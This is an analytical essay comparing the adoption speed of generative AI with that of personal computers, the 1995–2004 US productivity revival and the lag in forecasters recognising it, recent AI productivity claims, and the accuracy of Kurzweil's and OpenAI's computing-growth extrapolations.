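The total fell by more than 60%, and nearly all the fall was in incubation. Once companies decided to develop a product, they were only about two years faster than their predecessors. Products also spread through the economy faster between the wars than before 1920, but Lynn found only a slight further gain after 1945.

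Lynn's sample is small, with twenty cases across three periods. The last period has especially few because Lynn included only innovations whose development began by 1950. A list made in the 1960s also favours recent innovations that succeeded quickly, since nobody could yet recognise the slow ones as major. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries for the commission and found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past. He put the average time from invention to first use at about 14 years. It then took 1 to 15 more years for half the firms in an industry to adopt the innovation.

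Larger studies have since supported the basic claim. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries, using data that go back to the early nineteenth century. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Their lag ends when a technology arrives in a given country, while Lynn's ends when the first product goes on sale anywhere.

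How soon a technology arrives in a country is a poor guide to how much people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated the two separately for 25 technologies over two centuries. Poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. The growing gap in use helps explain why incomes diverged in the twentieth century even as technologies spread faster. The number of adopters can therefore rise quickly without a matching rise in output. Similarly, American productivity growth collapsed in 1973, after the lag from discovery to market had apparently been shrinking for decades.

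### Generative AI and the personal computer

Generative AI is now the usual example of a technology spreading at record speed. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) tested this in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by surveying Americans aged 18 to 64, copying the wording of questions the Census Bureau had asked about computers in 1984. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release. The gap was much wider outside work, at 34% against 5%, partly because home computers were expensive and ChatGPT has a free version.

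Adoption has since risen well above the 1984 figure. Total use of generative AI reached 54.6% of adults under 65 by August 2025, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). Quality Digest puts use at work at 37.4%, up from 33.3% a year earlier. The first version of the study by Bick and colleagues had put that earlier figure at 28%, so the revision of about five points was larger than the year's growth of about four. The revision also affects the comparison with computers. According to the working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, adoption at work was as fast as that of the PC, but according to the later journal version it was faster. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, from July 2026, still uses the older wording.

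The choice of start date affects the result even more. Bick and colleagues counted from each technology's first mass-market product, and say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. For computers, they chose the IBM PC of 1981 because it was the first computer to sell over a million units, but they note that three popular models, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977. Generative AI could similarly be dated from 2020, when OpenAI began letting developers build products on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 37% of American workers, a share that computers had reached by the Census Bureau's survey of October 1989.

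| Start of the clock | Years to reach about 37% of workers |
|---|---|
| Computers, from the Apple II and its rivals (1977) | 12 |
| Computers, from the IBM PC (1981) | 8 |
| Generative AI, from GPT-3 (2020) | 5 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT (2022) | just under 3 |

Generative AI is faster with any of these dates, so that finding is fairly secure. The size of its lead depends largely on which date is chosen, and ranges from about one and a half times to more than four times.

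Defining the product differently can change which technology seems to have spread faster. The Census Bureau asked workers whether they used "a computer", so its figures include people at terminals connected to mainframes, which businesses had been buying since the 1950s. Companies were buying AI software in the 1980s, yet fewer than 6% of American firms used machine learning or related techniques in 2017, according to research cited by Bick and colleagues. Someone who treats ChatGPT as the latest version of an old product will conclude that AI took decades to catch on. Generative AI also had an advantage over the PC, because most of its users already had a device and an internet connection.

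Surveys of firms show much less AI use than surveys of workers. In February 2024, only 5.4% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The figure is probably low in part because many employees use AI without any formal decision by their employer. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that AI use is higher in the United States than in Europe according to worker surveys, but lower according to firm surveys.

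Depth of use is harder to compare, because the 1984 census question only asked for a yes or no. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026 to ask workers which of their main tasks they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but only one occupation in six passed 70%. No task passed 70%, and according to Equitable Growth's summary of the study, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, fewer than 3% of tasks passed 50%. The researchers think use will deepen, because workers who have learned to use AI for one task tend to try it on others.

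Even very fast adoption might not cause a lasting acceleration in productivity. Bick and colleagues used the time workers said they saved in late 2024 to estimate a possible productivity gain of 1.1%. If all of that gain had come in the two years after ChatGPT's release, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. To keep growth that much higher, the time AI saves would have to keep rising by about the same amount every year. New users can provide some of that increase for a while, but after that it has to come from deeper use or better models.

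## The American productivity revival of 1995 to 2004

In a July 1987 review of a book about manufacturing, Robert Solow, an economist who had served on the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying more and more computers for years, yet productivity growth had not recovered from its fall in 1973. This became known as the Solow paradox. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes Solow's line in a discussion of AI.

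In 1994, Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that even very profitable computers could not add much to total output. Computers were common in offices, but they made up only about 2% of the country's capital stock.

In current official data, growth in output per hour in American business outside farming doubled from about 1.5% a year in 1973–1995 to about 3% a year in 1995–2004. Growth then fell back to roughly its old rate. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) shows a similar pattern for all business, with growth of 3.3% a year in 1996–2004 and 1.5% in 2005–22.

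The acceleration was real but temporary. Nine years of extra growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been on the old trend, and the later slowdown did not reverse that gain. Over half a century, the revival therefore looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over nine years. A forecaster who extended the 3% growth rate from 2004 to 2019 would have overestimated output per hour in 2019 by about a quarter.

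### Greenspan, Gordon and the computer makers

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, believed in the revival before it showed up in the official statistics. In September 1996 unemployment was just over 5%, and several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Greenspan argued that the official productivity figures had to be too low, because wages and profits were both rising while prices were fairly stable, and that combination is possible only if each hour of work produces more. Fed staff also found that the official figures implied decades of falling productivity in many service industries, which was hard to believe. The Fed left rates unchanged that month and raised them only once before the middle of 1999.

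By 1999 the productivity figures had improved, and economists were now debating the cause. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, adjusted the figures for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices. He concluded that productivity growth had not accelerated in the 99% of the economy outside computer hardware manufacturing. Computer factories were producing far more computing power per worker, but by his account their customers had gained little from it.

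Oliner and Sichel disagreed in a 2000 paper. Productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed nearly half a point of this rise to the growing use of information technology across the economy and about a quarter of a point to greater efficiency in making computers and chips.

Their method, growth accounting, multiplies the growth of a type of equipment by the share of national income it earns. If computers earn 2% of income and the stock of computing power per hour worked grows by 20% a year, computers add 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth. The calculation assumes that companies earned a normal return on their computers, so it can't prove that they did. Gordon could accept the half point from extra equipment and still deny that the rest of the economy was becoming more efficient.

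Later data changed all three positions and supported Greenspan's most, since the official growth rate for 1996 rose from 0.7% when first published to 2.5% two years later.

Gordon's claim about the other 99% of the economy held up poorly. Nordhaus (2002) broke productivity growth down by industry and found a substantial rebound outside computer and communications equipment manufacturing. Gordon's own estimate of trend growth rose from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

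Later evidence weakened the case that using computers raised productivity, but did not overturn it. Statisticians cut their estimate of productivity growth in 2000, the peak of the boom, from 4.4% to 2.8%. Spending on computers then collapsed, yet productivity grew even faster in 2002 and 2003. Companies may have needed several years to reorganise around computers they already owned, in which case computers would still be the cause. But economists using growth accounting count equipment's contribution when companies install it, so they recorded the gains of those years as unexplained efficiency.

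The economist John Fernald later found that the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 came mainly in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. This suggests that the technology had made a large but finite set of improvements possible, and that companies had already made most of them.

### Why forecasters took years to see it

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the trend estimates that official and private forecasters published at the time. (A journal version followed in 2007.) They then looked for a simple rule that would reproduce the estimates. The rule they chose updates the forecast once a year:

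new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

A forecaster who thinks the trend is 1.5% and then sees a year of 3% growth raises the estimate only to about 1.7%, closing 0.115 of the gap. This caution is reasonable because yearly productivity growth typically fluctuates by around 1.5 percentage points, about as much as the trend shifted in the 1970s and 1990s. The factor of 0.115, which statisticians call the gain, is the best choice when the trend typically moves each year by only about an eighth as much as the noise. A larger gain would pick up real changes sooner but would also react more to temporary swings.

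A forecaster this cautious learns slowly. If the true trend jumps from 1.5% to 3% and stays there, the forecaster's estimate will on average reach 2.2% after five years, close half the gap after almost six, and reach 2.6% after ten.

The table gives estimates of trend growth, in percent, published or calculated early in each year. The "rule" rows show the formula's results using the data available at the time and using the data as they stood in 2004.

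| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Rule, data of the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Rule, data of 2004 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

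Forecasters lowered their estimates in 1997, after the revival had already begun, and made their big upward revision in early 2000, so they took about five years to detect it.

Bad early data explain only part of the delay. The last row shows that even with the data available in 2004, the rule's estimate rises by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000. Much of the jump in 2000 came from new accounting methods, introduced in late 1999, rather than from the discovery of a revival. These methods added about 0.4 points a year to measured economic growth in 1987–94 and 0.2 points a year in 1995–98. This raised the estimated trend but made the acceleration slightly smaller, because the earlier years gained more.

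The slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognise. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth from 2.8% in 1971 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, six years after the slowdown began. Academic economists did not begin to agree that productivity growth had slowed until the end of the decade.

When an acceleration is temporary, forecasters who learn this slowly can be most optimistic just as it ends. The professional forecasters' average estimate was higher in 2004 than at any time in the previous nine years, just before growth halved. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that economists had thought the revival was the start of permanently faster growth.

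James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the New York Fed, tried to shorten the lag by adding data on workers' pay and household spending. In the long run, both tend to grow in step with productivity, so a lasting change in productivity growth should appear in all three. Their 2003 paper, *Tracking the New Economy*, uses a model in which the shared trend is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth state, and the forecaster calculates the probability of each. They argued that this method would have detected the 1990s switch within two years, whereas productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of any switch.

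A simplified example shows why extra series help. Suppose growth is 1.5% in the low state and 3% in the high state, with noise of 1.5 points, and a forecaster initially gives the high state a 5% probability. Each year of 3% growth multiplies the odds of the high state by about 1.65, so after five such years its probability is 39%. Adding a second, equally informative series with independent noise raises that to 89%.

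The method is less decisive in practice. The 2003 version put the switch in the mid-1990s, while the journal version by Kahn and Rich (2007) dated it to 1997. In late 2006, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, also by Kahn and Rich, reported that the trend was still strong despite weak recent data. By most later accounts, the revival had ended about two years earlier. Their model had identified the start of the revival after most of the evidence was available, which is easier than recognising its end as it happens.

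### Productivity growth in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has risen again, though by less than in the 1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is normal by postwar standards and fast only compared with the slow years before it.

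For the third quarter alone, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported annualised productivity growth of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Its estimate a month earlier had been 3.6%. In March 2026 the bureau also lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, attributes the rise to AI. In February 2026 he argued that productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that companies were entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The phrase draws on the theory of the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Companies that adopt a major technology first spend time on training and reorganisation, which counts as hours worked but produces nothing the statistics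 record.

The doubling depends on Brynjolfsson's comparison of an estimated growth rate of about 2.7% for 2025 with a ten-year average of 1.4%. The official figure was lower, at 2.2% for the full year, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Growth in 2024 was 2.7% as first published, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Growth has thus been faster than in the 2010s for several years, but it did not rise between 2024 and 2026, when AI use at work was spreading quickly.

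Brynjolfsson has also publicly bet Gordon $400 that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Given the growth so far, Gordon needs the rate to stay below about 0.8% a year until the end of 2029. But Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed little, because the decade began almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board doubt AI's role mainly because of that timing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, though they expect large effects eventually. Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but it reported gains of about 30% in customer support and software development, according to Lichtenberg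 (2026) in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*.

Several other causes could have raised output per hour, including a change in the mix of workers. According to an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This raises the average, just as the move from farms to factories did after the Second World War.

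Labour productivity can also rise because companies add equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* compares labour productivity with total factor productivity (also called multifactor productivity), adjusted for how hard companies use their workers and machines. Labour productivity has risen markedly since 2022, but the adjusted measure has not. If AI were making the whole economy more efficient, the adjusted measure should rise too. A J-curve, in which productivity figures are weak at first and strong later, could delay that rise, but this explanation is hard to test until the later figures are available.

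The best evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software publishers and data-processing companies, which both make AI and use it heavily. This again raises Gordon's old question of whether the gains will stay with the technology's producers or spread to their customers.

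Jason Furman, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle position. He estimated in an interview reported in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity has risen about 5 points more over that period than it would have at the previous business cycle's growth rate, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of the extra gain. He expects growth of around 2.5% a year and dismisses talk of 10%.

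### What data centres have added to GDP

Building AI data centres can raise economic output before anyone has used the AI productively, because companies have to pay for construction and equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated this effect in November using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but Furman found that this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

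Most of the difference is due to imports. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went to imported goods, such as chips and servers, which add nothing to American output. The trade data suggest the share could be even higher. In the model, the Fed also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing.

The rise in share prices has added about as much, because people spend more when they feel richer. Together the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if the whole GDP gain had come since mid-2024, when the spending took off, it would have added less than 0.3 points a year to growth.

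The effect is also mostly on the level of GDP rather than its growth rate. If spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the share due to construction and equipment reaches about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028 and stops growing. If the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Furman's estimates leave out any gains from using AI, which he calls "debatable and not large". They also come from a single model, and Furman warns on the project page, *What If?*, that it tends to produce small responses.

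A spending boom can also raise productivity for a while, as the recovery of the early 1960s did. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, says a key question is whether the recent gains are lasting benefits of AI or a temporary boost of this kind. In the 1990s revival, productivity kept growing quickly even after investment collapsed in 2001, which is strong evidence that the gains were more than a temporary boost. The current rise has not yet been tested by a similar fall in investment.

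Kevin Warsh, now chairman of the Federal Reserve, has argued that an AI productivity boom will leave room for lower interest rates. Leading academics rejected that argument in a Financial Times poll described in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. Warsh's case also looks weaker than Greenspan's, because Greenspan inferred hidden productivity growth partly from stable prices, while Li's figures put inflation at 3.7% in July 2026, well above the Fed's 2% target. Profits are rising quickly, as they were in 1996, but companies can raise profits by charging more as well as by becoming more productive.

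### How long a new revival would take to confirm

Suppose trend productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.5% at the start of 2023. Under the rule that Edge and colleagues describe, a forecaster's estimate would on average reach only 1.9% by the end of 2026 and pass 2%, the halfway point, in late 2028. Forecasters in the 1990s took five years to revise their estimates sharply, and the same delay after the 2023 rise would put the revision in early 2028.

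Those dates may be optimistic, because the possible change is smaller this time and the noise is probably no smaller. If yearly noise is 1.5 points and the trend has risen by 1.5 points, average growth takes about four years to reach two standard errors above the old trend, the usual statistical threshold. If the trend has risen by only one point, it takes about nine years, or until the end of 2031. The pandemic also makes the starting point uncertain. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks the large swing in productivity during the pandemic was probably mostly an artefact of which people were working and how intensively companies used their resources.

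Kahn and Rich's approach could give an earlier answer, but recent pay data do not point to a lasting rise in productivity growth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.4%. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A forecaster who trusts the old link between pay and productivity should therefore doubt that the productivity trend has changed. But AI might weaken that link by letting companies produce more without paying workers more, in which case pay would be a misleading guide.

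A dramatic acceleration could be detected much sooner, because the number of years required falls with the square of the size of the change. If productivity growth jumped to 5% a year, one year would be enough to cross the same threshold, and a second would help to rule out a rebound from a recession. Slow detection is therefore a good reason to keep an open mind about a gain of one percentage point a year, but it does little to defend the claim that AI has already set off explosive growth across the economy, because such growth would be hard to miss.

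## Growth in computing: Kurzweil's law of 2001 and OpenAI's count of 2018

The amount of computing a dollar buys has often doubled within two years, so a forecaster can check claims about it much sooner than claims about productivity. In 2001, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that this growth was speeding up. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Both claims started from a real acceleration but led to forecasts that were much too high.

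### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress compounds because each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to a new one, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors.

The essay's best-known forecast is that about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000, will occur in the twenty-first century. Kurzweil assumes that the pace doubles every ten years. The first decade, at twice the pace of 2000, adds 20 years of progress, the second adds 40, and all ten decades add up to 20,460. (If the pace rises continuously instead of in steps, the total is about 14,800.) But a quantity whose yearly gains double every ten years grows at a steady rate of about 7% a year, so the forecast involves no acceleration in percentage terms.

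By the same arithmetic, the first 100 years of progress take 25 calendar years, which ended in early 2026. Whether that happened depends on which quantity is measured, and Kurzweil does not name one. American output per hour rose by roughly 60% over those years. It was growing about 3% a year in 2000, so the rise equals about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, rather than 100. By this method, computing per dollar made many thousands of years of progress, even though its percentage growth slowed.

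Kurzweil's claim about computing is more precise, and it does describe acceleration. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic chart and found that the points curved upward. The doubling time had fallen from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001. He fitted this formula, where t is the calendar year:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

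This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

A small model explains why growth might follow such a curve. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the world's spending on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the total computing they buy, which is N times V. With k as a constant, this gives

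dV/dt = kNV

The percentage growth rate of V is therefore kN. Computing per dollar grows exponentially if spending is constant, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially if spending does. The solution printed in the essay mistakenly makes the growth rate rise only linearly. The model leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### Computing per dollar since 1900

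The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). He found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, followed by growth averaging 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The table compares the doubling times implied by Kurzweil's formula with measured ones. The first two measured figures follow from Nordhaus's estimates, and the third from AI Impacts' summary of them in *Trends in the cost of computing*. The last uses Epoch AI's comparison of two NVIDIA chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025.

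| | Kurzweil's formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | 3.2 years (from 1900) | about 30 years |
| 1940–2001 | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 1980s and 1990s | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 2016–2025 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

The formula fits the second half of the twentieth century well, but it fits earlier and later periods badly. Nordhaus's figures suggest a trend break around the Second World War, from very slow growth to fast growth. A smooth curve through such a break bends upward everywhere, so it shows growth speeding up before the break and continuing to speed up after it. Kurzweil was right that growth in the 1990s was unusually fast, but it did not speed up further. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly but that the fall had slowed since the mid-2010s.

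The last row of the table is the clearest test of Kurzweil's formula because it covers years after he wrote it. The GB300 offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100, while the formula gives an increase of about 800 times over the same nine years.

Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by about 2023. According to Epoch AI's figures, at the end of 2025 the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. The computing power of a brain therefore cost about $114,000, or roughly $63,000 in 2001 dollars. This comparison favors the forecast because it uses the chips' peak speeds and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. The hardware was about eight years behind Kurzweil's curve and falling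 further behind.

Recent spending also counts against his model. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, yet computing per dollar still doubled every 1.7 years, the same as over the whole nine years. This evidence isn't decisive, because AI chips are only part of the world's spending on computing and designers need years to turn extra money into better chips. But if spending sped up the growth in computing per dollar as much as the model assumes, some sign of it should probably have appeared by now.

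### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's other evidence is a history of major events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. He says the first steps of evolution took billions of years, early tools took tens of thousands, and fundamental changes in technology now take a few years.

A list like this can show acceleration even if history moved at a steady pace, because people record recent events in finer detail. Someone compiling a list may count the invention of farming, which took thousands of years and many separate discoveries, as one event, but count the personal computer, the internet and the web as three.

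Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 500 years ago then has a tenth of the chance of one from 50 years ago. The period from 1,000 to 100 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 100 to 10 years ago, so each supplies the same number of entries. If that number is five, the average gap is 180 years in the older period and 18 years in the newer one. The gaps keep shrinking towards the date of the list. In a list made in 1904, they would have shrunk towards 1904, when Henry Adams felt that history was rushing to a climax.

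In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered the charge of selective choice by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which showed much the same pattern. One person's taste is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the compilers could still share a bias, because they were all looking back from roughly the same date with much better records of recent centuries.

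The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled a list of his own, raised a different objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review that rejected the conclusion of Kurzweil's book. Modis argued that natural growth follows an S-curve (or logistic curve), which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil had already agreed in 2001 that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over when the old one slows, so the overall trend continues. That has happened several times in computing, though nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive on time or improve as quickly.

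Modis had forecast in 2002 that the rate of change was about to start falling. Twenty years later, Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* compared the exponential and logistic curves with events. The exponential trend implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033. This is a better test than fitting old events, because Modis had published the forecast in advance. Still, it depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone else might count the smartphone or the rise of deep learning (AI based on many-layered neural networks) and reach the opposite verdict.

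### OpenAI's count of training compute

Training compute is easier to define than a milestone. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated it for well-known AI systems released since 2012 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Training compute had risen more than 300,000-fold, compared with 7-fold if it had doubled every two years. A later addendum covered 1959 to 2012 and found a doubling time of about two years, so the growth after 2012 was a sharp break from the earlier trend.

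OpenAI included systems that were relatively well known, had "used a lot of compute for their time" and had published enough detail for an estimate. If a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed level of use, usually a third of the chips' peak. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system at the start of the trend, the two methods gave almost the same answer, about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* puts AlphaGo Zero's total at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

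OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But it warned that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would last.

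Those cost figures already implied an early end to the trend. A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5-fold a year. If chips delivered 50% more computation per dollar each year, the hardware cost of the largest run would still rise almost 8-fold a year. Starting from $5 million in 2018, it would have reached $1 trillion in about 2024. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined the limits of such growth two months after OpenAI's post.

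### What the trend implied for 2026

A quantity that doubles every 3.4 months doubles 28 times in eight years, growing by a factor of about 300 million. If we take AlphaGo Zero's total as the level in early 2018, the largest run of early 2026 should have used about 5 × 10³¹ operations.

According to Epoch AI, the largest run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released the model in 2025. An informal estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud, at around 10²⁷. OpenAI's trend was therefore too high by a factor of 50,000 to 100,000.

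No company could have kept up with the trend. The world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s by about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running all of them for three months at 40% of peak speed would provide about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. A single model on the trend would have needed more than 500 times as many.

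Extending the older trend gives an even larger error in the other direction. If training compute had doubled every two years after AlexNet, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Grok 4 used more than ten million times as much. From AlexNet to Grok 4, the average doubling time was about 5.1 months. OpenAI was right that the trend had broken, and the faster growth has lasted for more than a decade, but the rate it reported was too high to extrapolate.

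### How record-setting runs distort the rate

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated OpenAI's count with 123 notable systems, about eight times as many. They also found a break around 2010, when the doubling time fell from about 21 months to about 6 months. The table compares their estimates with OpenAI's and with the latest figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

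| | Systems | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, nearly the same period | 31 | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, longer period | over 90 | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems only | 16 | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | five largest at each date | since 2020 | 5.2 months |

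Sevilla and colleagues found almost the same growth rate as OpenAI over nearly the same years, so OpenAI had not made a large error in counting operations. The rate was high because OpenAI's trend ended at AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the program, had used about 22 times as much compute as any system before it, and AlphaGo Zero used even more. AlphaGo Zero's compute was more than 80 times what a straight line from AlexNet to Grok 4 gives for its date.

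Suppose training compute doubles every six months, so that it grows about 1,000-fold in five years. If the last system on the list used 100 times as much compute as the trend implies, the apparent growth is 100,000-fold and the apparent doubling time is 3.6 months. Other systems then take more than three years to catch up with this outlier. No system sets a new record during that time, so growth seems to have stopped.

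AlphaGo Zero kept its record for training compute until 2020 or 2021, depending on the estimates used. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years. OpenAI's analysis made growth look too fast because it ended with AlphaGo Zero, an outlier, and Lyzhov's made growth look too slow because it began with that same outlier.

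OpenAI's selection rule made this more likely by leaving out systems that used modest amounts of compute. The post lists some of them in an appendix, including the original transformer from 2017, the design behind today's language models. It used about 0.09 petaflop/s-days, roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero in the same year. Leaving out small systems is reasonable if the aim is to track the largest runs, and it does not bias the growth rate if the largest runs always exceed typical ones by the same factor. It does bias the rate if that factor jumps near the end of the series. People are also most likely to notice the growth and write about it when such a jump happens.

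Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting systems for this reason. They prefer to treat the largest systems since 2015 as a separate trend, created by companies with bigger budgets, though they are not confident the distinction is real. That trend also starts with the AlphaGo programs, and its slow growth did not last. Extending its doubling time of 9.9 months from 2022 gives about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run of mid-2025, but Grok 4 used about 35 times as much.

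### Training compute and the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The largest runs may not have kept up that pace in the past year. Another year of 5-fold growth after Grok 4 would have given about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, more than the informal estimate for Mythos and Spud. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have disclosed less. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so an error in one estimate could hide most of a year's growth.

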